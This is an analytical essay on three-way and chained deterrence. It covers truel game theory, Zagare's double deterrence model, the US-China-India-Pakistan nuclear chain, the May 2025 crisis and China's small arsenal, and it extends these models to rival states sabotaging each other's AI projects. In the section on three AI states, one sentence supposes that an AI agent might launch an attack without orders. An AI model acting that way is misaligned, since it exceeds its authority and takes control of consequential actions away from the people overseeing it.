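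Suppose Alice fires into the air. Bob then shoots at Charles and hits two times in three, which leaves Alice with the first shot against Bob. If Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice has the first shot against Charles. Her chance of winning is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63,

or 39.7 per cent. If she shoots at Charles and misses, she is where she would have been after firing into the air. If she hits him, Bob gets the next shot at her. She survives it one time in three and then has her 3/7 chance, which gives

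2/3 × 25/63 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/7 = 59/189,

or 31.2 per cent. Shooting at Bob is worse still, because a hit leaves her facing Charles on his turn. She can then win only if she misses, and her chance is 50/189.

| Alice's first shot | Alice wins | Bob wins | Charles wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Into the air | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| At Charles | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| At Bob | 26.5% | 25.4% | 48.1% |

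The blog post *Martin Gardner and the Three Way Duel* (2009) points out that if Alice misses on purpose, she is the most likely to survive and Charles the least likely. The table also shows why she and Bob would struggle to form an alliance. Bob would gain 16 percentage points if she helped him against Charles, but she would lose more than eight, so she has a reason to break the pact with her first shot. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) reports that Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed many versions of the game in 1997 and found that pacts are fragile and the best marksman is weak under many different rules.

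Alice can keep her advantage even when holding fire is no longer her best tactic. In a version that Shubik proposed in 1954, chance decides which survivor fires next. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives the results for players who hit 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The weakest should shoot at the strongest, since holding fire no longer guarantees the first shot in the final duel. The weakest still wins most often, 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the middle player and 30 per cent for the strongest.

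Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracy in turn before Shubik's game begins, each seeing what the earlier players chose. The opening player picks 50 per cent, the next picks 100 per cent, and the last picks slightly less than 50 per cent. Their chances of winning are about 25, 33 and 42 per cent respectively, so the last player does best by being the least accurate.

### When the victim can shoot back

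A player who is hit in the truel is out of the game, whereas a state with a second-strike capability can still retaliate after an attack. The truel can include retaliation if each player gets one last shot, with their usual aim, at whoever hits them. If Bob hits Charles, Bob is certain to die, because Charles never misses. If Charles hits Bob, Charles has only a one-in-three chance of surviving Bob's last shot. Bob and Charles therefore have much less reason to start a fight.

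Alice would gain more from such a fight, since it might kill both her rivals, but she has less reason to expect one. A state that hopes to profit from a nuclear war between two others is in the same position. That state might also suffer from fallout, a collapse in trade or a stray attack, none of which the game includes.

The game also gives its players an aim that most governments don't have. The players must fight until one is left, whereas a state can be safe while its rivals exist. If the players cared only about staying alive, all three could fire into the air forever. Flitney and Abbott describe a related result for three players who never miss, have unlimited ammunition, and prefer to survive with as few others as possible. Whoever shoots one rival becomes the target of the other, so nobody shoots and all three survive. This version most resembles nuclear deterrence, and it depends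 on there being no known last round, because in that round a player could shoot without fear of retaliation. A state that expects superintelligence to settle its rivalries for good may think it has reached such a round.

American strategists have nevertheless drawn advice from the standard version. Deaile (2021), in *The Problem with Three*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University, casts China as the worst shot. Its missiles were less accurate than American ones, and he compares its promise not to use nuclear weapons first to firing into the air. He concludes that the United States should be the fastest and most accurate gunfighter, so that the others keep their weapons holstered. But in the truel, both opponents want to shoot the most accurate player. Deaile concedes that players in a truel try to eliminate their opponents, while deterrence is meant to keep weapons holstered. This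 difference removes most of the reason to use the truel here. Accuracy is also a poor measure of China's ability to retaliate, since a missile too inaccurate to hit a silo can still destroy a city.

In *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a report for US Strategic Command, Astorino-Courtois (2021) applies the three-way duel to different levels of conflict. Below the level of armed conflict, where China and Russia use trade pressure and other non-military means, she regards the United States as the weakest of the three. Her analysis suggests that the United States should not escalate to a level where it is stronger, because if Russia and China feared each other more than they feared the United States, they would turn these methods on each other. In a conventional war the United States is the strongest, which gives the other two a reason to combine against it. In a nuclear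 crisis each can deter the others with a small force. She adds that the "winner" is ultimately whichever state can stand by while the others fight.

Her advice for the lowest level depends on Russia and China fearing each other more than they fear Washington. Their cooperation on missile warning suggests they currently do not. Players in the truel cannot be friends in this way, because each one plans to end with the other two dead.

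### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare's model starts instead from his argument in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself. It assumes that leaders are rational when a rival's threat deters them, but irrational enough to carry out a mutually ruinous threat of their own. He and Kilgour, who also worked on the truel, built a theory in which players choose rationally at every point in a game, including points they never expect to reach. Game theorists call a solution that meets this standard a subgame perfect equilibrium, hence the "perfect" in the theory's name.

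In this theory, a threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than the status quo, and credible if the state making it would rather carry it out than give in. In the theory's basic two-player game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, and a defender decides whether to resist. If the defender resists, the challenger either backs down or fights.

Suppose neither side would fight. The defender can safely resist a demand because the challenger will then back down. The challenger foresees this humiliation and makes no demand, so deterrence succeeds even though the defender's threat to fight is not credible. If the challenger would fight but the defender still would not, the defender gives in and deterrence fails.

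Zagare therefore concludes that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, while a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient. The theory supports minimum deterrence, in which a state keeps no larger an arsenal than it needs. This is consistent with Waltz's preference for small forces but not with his relaxed view of proliferation.

### The double deterrence game

Zagare (2023) notes in *Double deterrence* that two-player models still work for a defender with two possible opponents if those opponents pursue separate disputes or act together as one. His new game covers the remaining case, in which one opponent acts only after the other has upset the status quo. According to Astorino-Courtois, Zagare suspects that most conflicts involving the United States, Russia and China would be separate disputes. He therefore probably considers the case in his game less common,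 but it is the one that worries people who write about opportunistic aggression.

Zagare calls the opponents the primary and secondary challengers. The game is easier to follow if we call them the challenger and the bystander. The bystander may be the stronger of the two.

1. The challenger leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand.
2. If there is a demand, the defender complies or defies it.
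3. If the defender complies, the challenger has won. The bystander can now make its own demand, and the defender must comply with that too or fight the bystander.
4. If the defender defies the challenger, the challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, there is a conflict, and the bystander stays out or joins in against the defender.

Every player would like to win, but they differ in what they would do to avoid losing.

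| Player | Type | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Staunch | Fight the challenger, even if the bystander joins in; also fight the bystander alone |
| Defender | Semi-staunch | Fight the challenger, even if the bystander joins in; comply with a later demand by the bystander |
| Defender | Semi-submissive | Comply with the challenger if it would press on; fight the bystander alone |
| Defender | Submissive | Comply with either opponent if the alternative is a fight |
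| Challenger | Hesitant | Back down if the defender defies it |
| Challenger | Determined | Press on if the defender defies it |
| Challenger | Cautious | Press on only if it expects the bystander to join in |
| Bystander | Persistent and opportunistic | Risk a fight on its own, and join one that has begun |
| Bystander | Restrained and opportunistic | Avoid a fight on its own, but join one that has begun |
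| Bystander | Restrained and reluctant | Avoid a fight on its own, and stay out of one that has begun |

When players have complete information, they know each other's types, and the game can be solved by backward induction, which works from the last decision back to the first. In Zagare's example, the defender is submissive, the challenger is hesitant, and the bystander is persistent and opportunistic, which is the worst kind of bystander for a defender unwilling to fight.

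If the defender complied with the challenger, the bystander would make its own demand, knowing that the defender would comply again. Complying with the challenger therefore means losing to both. If the defender defied the challenger instead, the hesitant challenger would back down rather than fight, and the bystander would have no fight to join, so the defender does better by defying. The challenger foresees this and makes no demand, because it prefers the status quo to backing down. The status quo survives even though the defender would not have fought either of them.

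If the challenger is determined, the result is the opposite. Defiance would lead to a fight with both opponents, the defender's worst outcome, so the defender complies with the challenger and then with the bystander.

### How much the bystander matters

There are four types of defender, three of challenger and three of bystander, which makes 36 combinations. Under Zagare's rules the status quo survives in 26 of them and fails in ten.

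| Challenger | Defender would fight it | Defender would rather comply than fight |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Holds (6) | Holds (6) |
| Cautious | Holds (6) | Holds if the bystander is reluctant (2); fails if it is opportunistic (4) |
| Determined | Holds (6) | Fails (6) |

Zagare finds that the bystander's type makes a significant difference in only four of the 36 games, which correspond to the four failures with a cautious challenger. He advises a defender to keep its own threat credible and to reduce the challenger's willingness to risk a confrontation. He thinks discouraging the bystander is also useful but should not be the main aim, because a bystander of this kind never gets to act if the defender deters the challenger.

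Nothing in the model makes the 36 combinations equally likely, so the four in which the bystander matters could account for more or less than 11 per cent of disputes. If most challengers are cautious, a defender that is reluctant to fight has to worry about the bystander in most of its disputes. Zagare accepts that the defender should pay more attention to the bystander in that case.

His historical example also fits awkwardly with his advice. He notes that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck tried to neutralise Austria to reduce the chance of conflict with Russia, and allied with it in 1879. In the game's terms, Bismarck dealt with the bystander to restrain the challenger, which would make sense if he thought Russia was cautious.

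The more serious limitation is the assumption that a defender willing to fight the challenger would also rather fight both opponents than comply. Zagare says it is unclear how well his conclusion would hold under a weaker assumption. This can be tested by adding a defender that would fight the challenger alone but would comply to avoid fighting both. This defender complies with a determined challenger if the bystander is opportunistic, because it expects to have to fight both. If the bystander is reluctant, the defender would fight, so the challenger makes no demand. The same happens with a cautious challenger. Deterrence fails in four of the nine combinations of challenger and bystander, each time because of the bystander.

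This type of defender is plausible. Planners concerned with the two-peer problem fear that the United States would be in this position, with enough forces for one major war but not two. For such a state, discouraging the bystander could matter as much as deterring the challenger.

### Uncertainty and the danger zone

Governments rarely know what their rivals would do in a crisis. Zagare therefore also solves a simplified version of the game in which the challenger and defender are unsure of each other's type. A numerical example, not his, shows where the bystander comes in. Suppose the challenger values a win at 10, the status quo at 5 and backing down at 0. If it is determined, it values a fight at 2. Let p be the chance that the defender would fight, and assume that a defender unwilling to fight complies. A determined challenger makes a demand if

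10(1 − p) + 2p > 5,

which means that p is below 62.5 per cent. A hesitant challenger would get 0 instead of 2 if it met resistance, so it needs p to be below 50 per cent.

A cautious challenger behaves like a determined one if it expects help and like a hesitant one if it does not. When p is above 62.5 per cent, neither type would make a demand, and when p is below 50 per cent, both types could gain from one. The bystander's attitude therefore changes the decision only when p is between 50 and 62.5 per cent. This is why Zagare finds that the secondary challenger has most influence when the defender's credibility is intermediate. He also expects challengers to be cautious mainly when their own credibility is intermediate.

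He then connects this range to the balance of power. If the challenger is rising or the defender is declining, he expects a danger zone just before or after the challenger reaches parity. This step is less well supported than the rest because the model doesn't include military strength. He has to assume that a state becomes less willing to fight as its rival catches up. That may be true of conventional forces, but two states with secure nuclear arsenals might be equally afraid of war whichever was ahead.

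Zagare also assumes that giving in to the challenger does not make the defender look weaker to the bystander. American supporters of the "domino theory" believed the opposite during the Cold War, although he finds little evidence for their view. If they were right, every concession would make the bystander's demand more likely. He also doubts the value of clever tactics for changing an opponent's choices during a crisis. Governments seldom use them, and they generally fail. He prefers conditional cooperation, in which a state treats others as they treat it.

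### Three AI states

Suppose Charles is the United States, Bob is China, Alice is a middle AI power, and a shot is an attempt to sabotage a rival's AI project. Sabotage is more like a gunshot than a nuclear strike is, in that a disabled AI project cannot disable the attacker's project in return. The victim's government could still retaliate by other means, including military ones, so the United States and China may be less willing to attack each other than Charles and Bob are in the duel.

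Even if they did attack each other, the trailing state would benefit only if the survivor could not attack it at once. Alice does well in the truel because the winner of the fight between Bob and Charles has to let her shoot next. A leader in AI might not have to wait, particularly if its systems were improving themselves. If the rules of the truel let a player who scores a hit shoot again immediately, Alice's chance of winning by firing into the air falls to 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, because whoever wins the other fight turns on her straight away. Her chance if she fires at Charles is 13/63, or 20.6 per cent. Standing aside is then the worse choice, and the weakest player is no longer the most likely to win.

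The same point applies to delays. Suppose the middle power is 18 months behind both leaders. If each leader sabotages the other and both lose a year, the gap shrinks to six months. If only one of them loses a year, the middle power is still 18 months behind the other, which now has no close competitor. A middle power should therefore welcome a struggle between the leaders only if it expects it to set both back. It also has to keep developing its own systems in the meantime, which would be difficult if the struggle cut off its supply of chips or cloud services.

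Ferguson's version also suggests that if rivals attack whichever state seems most advanced, a state might have an incentive to look slightly less advanced than its closest competitor. It could keep its best systems secret or delay their release. Actually falling behind would be riskier, because the state that nobody attacks might build superintelligence first.

The double deterrence game applies more naturally to a crisis over a particular project. Suppose Beijing threatens to sabotage a new American system unless Washington stops training it, while Moscow watches. If Washington complied, Moscow could demand limits of its own. If Washington refused and Beijing attacked, Moscow could attack as well or steal American models while the companies' security teams were busy. Theft takes fewer resources than war and may leave no clear evidence of who did it. Even a government that would never join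 a military conflict could therefore be an opportunistic bystander in a crisis over AI.

However, Moscow's opportunism would not necessarily encourage Beijing. A cautious challenger wants a partner that will divide the defender's attention and share the blame. Secret theft by Moscow would do little to help with either, and it could give Moscow a system that Beijing would also fear. Beijing might therefore prefer Moscow to stay out, unlike the rivals in the volunteer's dilemma, who each want another to act.

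Both models leave out much that could decide such a crisis. Zagare's bystander can be neutral or hostile to the defender, but it cannot be an ally that helps. Players in the truel know one another's accuracy exactly, and Zagare's players are uncertain only about one another's willingness to fight. AI developers can make progress in secret, so a government may misjudge a rival's capabilities as well as its willingness to fight. A shot in Flitney and Abbott's game can miss but cannot hit the wrong person, whereas sabotage software can spread beyond its target. An AI agent might also attack without orders. Experts interviewed by Astorino-Courtois thought a nuclear conflict among the United States, Russia and China was unlikely, but they largely agreed that miscalculation and miscommunication would be the cause if one occurred.

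*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger of a disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

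A simplified calculation shows how adding developers and letting them see each other's positions can each reduce safety. Suppose that each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and that a developer can make up a shortfall in capability by cutting the same amount of safety. All the developers know each other's positions, and the runner-up abandons safety altogether because it cannot win otherwise. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its level of safety within its margin of capability over the runner-up. With n developers, that margin averages 1/(n + 1), so it falls from 33 per cent of the scale with two developers to 25 per cent with three and 17 per cent with five. If the runner-up did not know that it was behind, it might not cut safety so far.

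This complicates the case for transparency under MAIM. Knowing more about a rival's project may prevent a mistaken attack, but a trailing state can also learn that it must take more risks to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* cannot show which effect would be larger, because it models developers who race but cannot sabotage one another.

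## The United States, China, India and Pakistan: a chain of deterrence

The linked nuclear rivalries in southern Asia form a deterrence chain, in which one state's response to a second state alarms a third. Pakistan arms against India, India arms against Pakistan and China, and China arms mainly against the United States, which sees neither India nor Pakistan as a threat. This differs from the truel, in which any player can shoot any other.

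*The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) reports on a 15-month Brookings Institution project that brought together former officials and scholars from the four countries. The participants thought that American missile defences and long-range precision weapons could lead China to react, that India might then respond to China, and that Pakistan might respond to India. A decision in Washington could therefore unintentionally affect Pakistan's arsenal. The project left out Russia to keep the discussions manageable.

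### Following missile defence along the chain

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004, saying it needed them against countries such as North Korea. A state that worries about interceptors can put several warheads on each missile, so that more arrive than the defence can stop. Warheads that can each hit a separate target are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). According to Kristensen and Korda, China had the technology from the early 1980s but did not use it until 2014, when it added MIRVs to its DF-5B missile.

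India first tested the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in 2012. India doesn't need that range against Pakistan, which its shorter-range missiles can already reach. In March 2024 it tested the Agni-V with multiple warheads. Pakistan's equivalent is the Ababeel, a medium-range missile. In 2017 Pakistan's military described it as an answer to missile defences in the region, meaning India's. More than six years passed between two of its tests, and unconfirmed reports say that another test failed in August 2025. Kristensen and Korda think it unlikely that Pakistan had deployed the missile by January 2026.

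| Year | State | Step | Stated or likely reason |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2004 | United States | Interceptors in Alaska | North Korean missiles |
| 2006 | India | First test of a missile interceptor | Mainly Pakistani missiles |
| 2014 | China | MIRVs on the DF-5B | American missile defences |
| 2017 | Pakistan | First test of the Ababeel | Indian missile defences |
| 2024 | India | Agni-V test with MIRVs | China |

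These dates don't fit a chain in which each country reacted only to the one before it, from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. Pakistan tested a multiple-warhead missile seven years before India did. It was worried about India's interceptors, which India had developed largely because of Pakistani missiles, so Pakistan was partly responding to the effects of its own missile program. India's weapons scientists were also talking publicly about MIRVs by 2013, before China had deployed any.

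### Why India and Pakistan cannot settle their arsenals alone

Suppose India wants 30 per cent as many warheads as China, and Pakistan wants 90 per cent as many as India. These ratios are invented for illustration and chosen to fit the January 2026 estimates. With 620 Chinese warheads, India wants 186 and Pakistan 167, close to the 190 and 170 they are thought to have. If China builds up to 1,000, India wants 300 and Pakistan 270.

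Suppose India and Pakistan had agreed to stop at 200 warheads each. Pakistan would be content, because it would want only 180. But India would want 300 against China, even if Pakistan gave up all its weapons. India would therefore have a reason to break the agreement, or to refuse it if it expected China to keep building.

Einhorn and Sidhu report that India believes bilateral controls with Pakistan would limit its options against China. They suggest that some kinds of restraint in South Asia might first require restraint by the United States and China.

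India and Pakistan have had more success with agreements that don't limit the forces India keeps to deter China. Under an agreement that took effect in 1991, they exchange lists of nuclear facilities each year and promise not to attack them. A 2007 agreement requires each to tell the other about nuclear accidents. They might also be able to limit weapons useful only against each other, such as very short-range missiles. Limiting India's longer-range missiles would be harder. Syed Muhammad Ali, who wrote the project's paper on Pakistan, argues that India's most accurate and ready missiles are more useful against Pakistan than against China, whatever India says they are for.

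### Where the chain closes on itself

China is both India's rival and Pakistan's main military supplier. Western officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and SIPRI estimates that China provided about four-fifths of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024. India therefore sees some Pakistani capabilities as pressure from China. Indian officials also worry about fighting both countries at once.

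The United States has moved closer to India, partly to balance China. A civil nuclear agreement completed in 2008 let India import reactor fuel even though it had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan objected that India could then save its own uranium for weapons.

Pakistan's missiles also connect the last state in the chain to the first, the United States. Pakistan tested the Shaheen-III, with a range of 2,750 kilometres, in March 2015. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the country's nuclear planning for more than 15 years and took part in the Brookings project, said Pakistan needed that range to reach India's Andaman and Nicobar islands. In December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the agency that runs Pakistan's ballistic missile programme. Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, warned that Pakistan might eventually be able to strike the United States. Pakistan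 insists that its missiles are meant only for India.

In a simple model, such a loop matters only if all four states react strongly. If each state answers the previous state's increase with a fraction r of it, the increase returns to the first state at r⁴ of its original size. After repeated rounds, the first state's total increase is 1/(1 − r⁴) times the original. When r is one half, the loop adds only 7 per cent, but when r is 0.9, the total is nearly three times the original. If any one state hardly reacts, the loop adds almost nothing. So far the United States has answered Pakistan's missiles with sanctions and has given little sign of building weapons because of them.

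### How strongly each state reacts to the next

Pakistan's reactions to India are the easiest to document. Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s with India as its main concern, and it tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. It later developed the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile, in response to "Cold Start", an Indian army idea for quick, shallow attacks into Pakistan with conventional forces. A limit on India's nuclear weapons would therefore not have removed Pakistan's reason for developing the Nasr.

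India's reaction to China is weaker. Kristensen and Korda find that Indian nuclear planning has increasingly emphasized long-range weapons over the past decade, apparently with China in mind. They think India may have begun to deploy a few warheads on a submarine in peacetime. But SIPRI's estimate of the Indian stockpile rose only from 150 to 190 warheads between January 2020 and January 2026, while its estimate for China rose from 320 to 620. If India had kept a fixed share of China's total, as in the invented example, its stockpile would have nearly doubled.

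India doesn't always react to Pakistan either. In the project's paper on India, Rajesh Rajagopalan says that Pakistan's nuclear programme pushed a reluctant India towards the bomb in the 1980s. He argues that India has not since tried to match Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons or its pace of warhead production, because it wants nuclear weapons only for retaliation.

The link from the United States to China rests on China's fear that its small arsenal might not survive an attack. But China also has domestic reasons for developing weapons technology. Zhao Tong, who wrote the paper on China, says that Beijing sometimes develops a technology just to master it, because its leaders believe China must not fall behind other major powers. Kristensen and Korda list other causes that apply to nuclear states generally, including ageing weapons, corporate lobbying and media hype, but they think the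 wish to keep a secure second-strike capability is perhaps the most important.

Events in August 2025 show how hard it is to separate these causes. That month, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a national air and missile defence project called Sudarshan Chakra, and Pakistan announced a new rocket force for conventional missiles. Both decisions are easier to explain by the fighting three months earlier, when Pakistan fired missiles and drones at India, than by anything that happened in Washington or Beijing. But India's project also came seven months after President Trump announced Golden Dome, so it might look like the next step in the chain.

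Chinese pressure on India can even relieve Pakistan. After Chinese and Indian troops fought in Ladakh in 2020, India moved some units from the Pakistani border to the Chinese one. An article in South Asian Voices at the time mentions fears that Pakistan would exploit the border crisis, and predictions that the crisis would push India closer to the United States. It concludes that the region is hard to understand as a set of separate pairs. The evidence supports this, but the chain explains why governments refuse arms limits better than it predicts how many weapons they will build.

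### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, notes that India released little evidence of a link to Pakistan. Most foreign governments accepted the charge anyway because of Pakistan's history of supporting militant groups. A 2026 Small Wars Journal article sympathetic to Pakistan criticises India for attacking on the basis of contested attribution before exhausting diplomacy.

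Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. It avoided military targets, but some strikes reached deeper into Pakistani Punjab than any since 1971. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. It claimed six, and the Stimson Center finds evidence for up to four. The Modern War Institute at West Point puts Pakistan's claim at five and considers at least two losses independently confirmed. On 31 May, India's chief of defence staff admitted losses but gave no number. India later claimed to have shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

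The next two nights were mainly a drone war, the first between the two countries. India reported Pakistani attacks on 15 places and replied by sending Israeli-made drones against air-defence radars. It called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan denied attacking, so the Pakistani public saw India's reply as new aggression. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained that their government should already have hit back. The denial may have given Pakistan's leaders more freedom at first, but it made India's attempt to respond proportionately harder to recognise.

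India greatly widened its attacks on the night of 9–10 May, hitting at least 11 sites. One was the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the offices that manage Pakistan's nuclear planning. Kristensen and Korda think that some of the bases India struck have nuclear missions. There is almost no evidence for rumours that India also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian Air Force denies doing so. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, but they caused little visible damage.

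On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. The two armies agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in the four days.

### Outside help and escalation control

American officials were slow to get involved. On 8 May, Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what CNN described as alarming intelligence, he phoned Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then appears to have persuaded Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, to seek a ceasefire. India says that the two countries settled the matter directly and denies Trump's claim that he used trade as an inducement. The Stimson Center concludes that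 the United States played a major role and that no other outside government seems to have been as effective. Nobody has established whether China urged restraint.

China's military role is also in dispute. Pakistan used Chinese J-10 fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defences. Pervaiz, in *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, calls the conflict the first significant contest between advanced Chinese and Western arms. Small Wars Journal attributes Pakistan's success to connecting its Chinese systems in one network. An American official told Reuters that a J-10 had helped bring down Indian aircraft. The Indian Air Force denies that any PL-15 hit its target, and a retired Indian general thinks the HQ-9 was a more likely cause of the losses. India's decision not to attack Pakistani air defences on the first night may also have contributed to them. By 10 May, India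 could largely get past those defences.

Chellaney (2025), in *Lessons from India-Pakistan war*, claims that China also gave Pakistan satellite data in real time. India's deputy army chief made a similar accusation in July 2025, but Munir denied receiving outside help. If the accusation is true, China, also a rival of India, helped Pakistan direct the battle as well as arming it. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that China now figures more prominently in India's planning for a conflict with Pakistan.

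Both sides tried to control escalation and partly succeeded. They kept their aircraft out of each other's airspace, and their armies did not try to seize territory. But the final night was so confused that neither could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. Either could have found a reason to continue, but they stopped because neither wanted another round.

The lessons India and Pakistan drew could make the next crisis more dangerous. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), written from an Indian perspective, argues that clear objectives leave room for punitive strikes and that the use of air power has become normal. According to Dawn, officials on both sides now think that conventional escalation is possible without crossing the nuclear threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that India's responses to terrorist attacks grew more intense across three crises between 2016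 and 2025, and that Pakistan's responses also grew in 2019 and 2025. If each crisis begins near the level at which the last one ended, the two countries have less room to escalate before they reach the nuclear threshold.

The fact that India and Pakistan have so far avoided nuclear war is weak evidence that they are safe from it. A commentary in ThePrint counts the 2025 crisis as the sixth since both states acquired nuclear weapons. If each crisis had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all six would still have been 53 per cent. The same commentary warns that an amendment to Pakistan's constitution after the 2025 crisis gave the army sole authority over nuclear command. In the next crisis, Pakistan's commanders may therefore have less need for civilian leaders' agreement.

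### From missiles to AI

An AI version of the chain would begin with the United States. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, while American companies continued to build the leading models. China's spending on domestic substitutes is consistent with a response to the United States, although China already wanted to depend less on foreign chips before the controls.

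The next link, from China to India, is less certain. India announced an AI programme worth $1.25 billion in 2024, as Mirza (2025) notes in a Pakistani policy journal. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister said the country would build its own foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system. The timing suggests that China's success influenced India, but R1's low cost would have interested India even if China had been friendly. India's programme focuses largely on local languages, public services and help for start-ups.

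Pakistan approved a national AI policy in July 2025 that focuses on training people and spreading the technology through the economy. There is no good evidence that it is trying to build frontier AI in response to India, so for frontier AI the last link in the chain, between India and Pakistan, is conjecture.

An AI chain might also work differently from the nuclear one. Because India relies on American chips, the United States can decide how strongly India can respond to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India's chip imports, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. No state has similar control over India's supply of warheads. Pakistan can download the open models that Chinese companies publish, so it doesn't have to wait for India to react to China. A new capability might reach India and Pakistan on the same day.

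Military AI provides firmer evidence of a link between India and Pakistan, though much of it comes from partisan sources. Mirza reports that India has placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China, and that it received its first armed drone swarms in 2023. He adds that the drones could attack nuclear delivery vehicles, but this is a Pakistani fear and doesn't prove that India plans to use them that way. Hussain similarly worries in *South Asia's AI arms race* that AI will encourage India's leaders to adopt more aggressive doctrines.

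In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) concludes that India's AI-related weapons are not strongly connected to its nuclear forces, though they could be in future. She finds signs that India uses AI to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles and to manage systems aboard warships, including nuclear vessels. Indian officials mostly discuss AI for uncrewed systems, for uses from border security to anti-submarine warfare. The survey does not cover Pakistan, for which there is less public evidence. Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020, but little is known about what it has put into service.

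Accounts differ on AI's role in the May 2025 fighting. An article in South Asian Voices (2026) says that attackers used AI targeting against major cities and military installations, and an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post describes AI in command systems as central to the conflict. The Stimson Center's detailed account attributes none of the strikes to AI targeting. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. India reportedly used the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can find and attack a radar without an operator choosing the target, but Israel was already exporting it in the 1990s.

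In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Khan (2026) says AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in the region. She worries more about AI in conventional forces, which could give leaders less time to decide and make attacks easier to deny. In May 2025, Pakistan's denials caused confusion even though India could see the drones. A cyberattack on communications used by both conventional and nuclear forces might also persuade leaders to act before they lost control of their weapons.

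India and Pakistan would also find it hard to limit military AI between themselves. Pakistan has called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. India accepts that human judgement is essential, but like China it has not endorsed the declarations on responsible military AI that dozens of other states support. One possible explanation is the deterrence chain. India uses the same kind of AI system to watch its borders with Pakistan and China, so a limit that reassured Pakistan could weaken India against China.

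## China's small arsenal: deterrence through an attacker's doubt

India manages with fewer than a third as many warheads as China, but China once faced a far wider gap with the United States and the Soviet Union. Fravel and Medeiros show in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* that in the mid-1980s each of those arsenals was more than fifty times as large as China's. The Chinese force was also easy to attack. Crews needed hours to prepare the missiles, the bombers had no shelters, and the only missile submarine never went on patrol. A Soviet or American planner could have hoped to destroy the whole force, but could not have guaranteed that no weapons would survive.

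### How much doubt was enough

Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, uses "first strike uncertainty" to mean the probability that a state that attacks first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. Retaliation is assured if some weapons would survive even a complete surprise attack and strike back. Wu describes four ways to achieve this: building a very large number of weapons, keeping a quiet missile submarine at sea at all times, holding silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keeping mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these in 2013. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and it stored its mobile missiles underground, with most of the warheads elsewhere.

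China relied on hiding its missiles. When a missile crew on the road learned that a foreign satellite was about to pass, it stopped and put up camouflage. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against relying too heavily on this example, because American intelligence watches China's missiles much more closely than it watched Iraq's.

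To find out how much doubt deters an attacker, Wu tries to identify when foreign and Chinese leaders began to believe that China could retaliate.

| Period | Main Chinese nuclear weapons | American and Soviet view | Chinese leaders' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969–71 | A few bombers and DF-2 missiles | China could not retaliate | China could not retaliate |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 mobile DF-3 missiles | China could retaliate | China could not retaliate |
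| Mid-1980s | About 110 DF-3s, 8 DF-4s and 2 DF-5s | China could retaliate | China could retaliate |

In August 1971 Kissinger said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. Three years later American intelligence judged that China had a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. China had gained that ability from about 25 DF-3 missiles, although each needed a convoy of service trucks and about four hours of preparation.

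Chinese leaders took another ten years to feel the same confidence because they knew that few of their missile regiments could launch anything without engineers from the factories or test ranges. Every year, after the veterans left the army, the units could not operate their missiles for about six months. Satellites could not show these weaknesses. Wu thinks this gap in perception helped to keep the peace, since foreign governments assumed the missiles worked and China knew how weak it was. But the deterrent therefore rested partly on a secret, which a well-placed spy could have given away.

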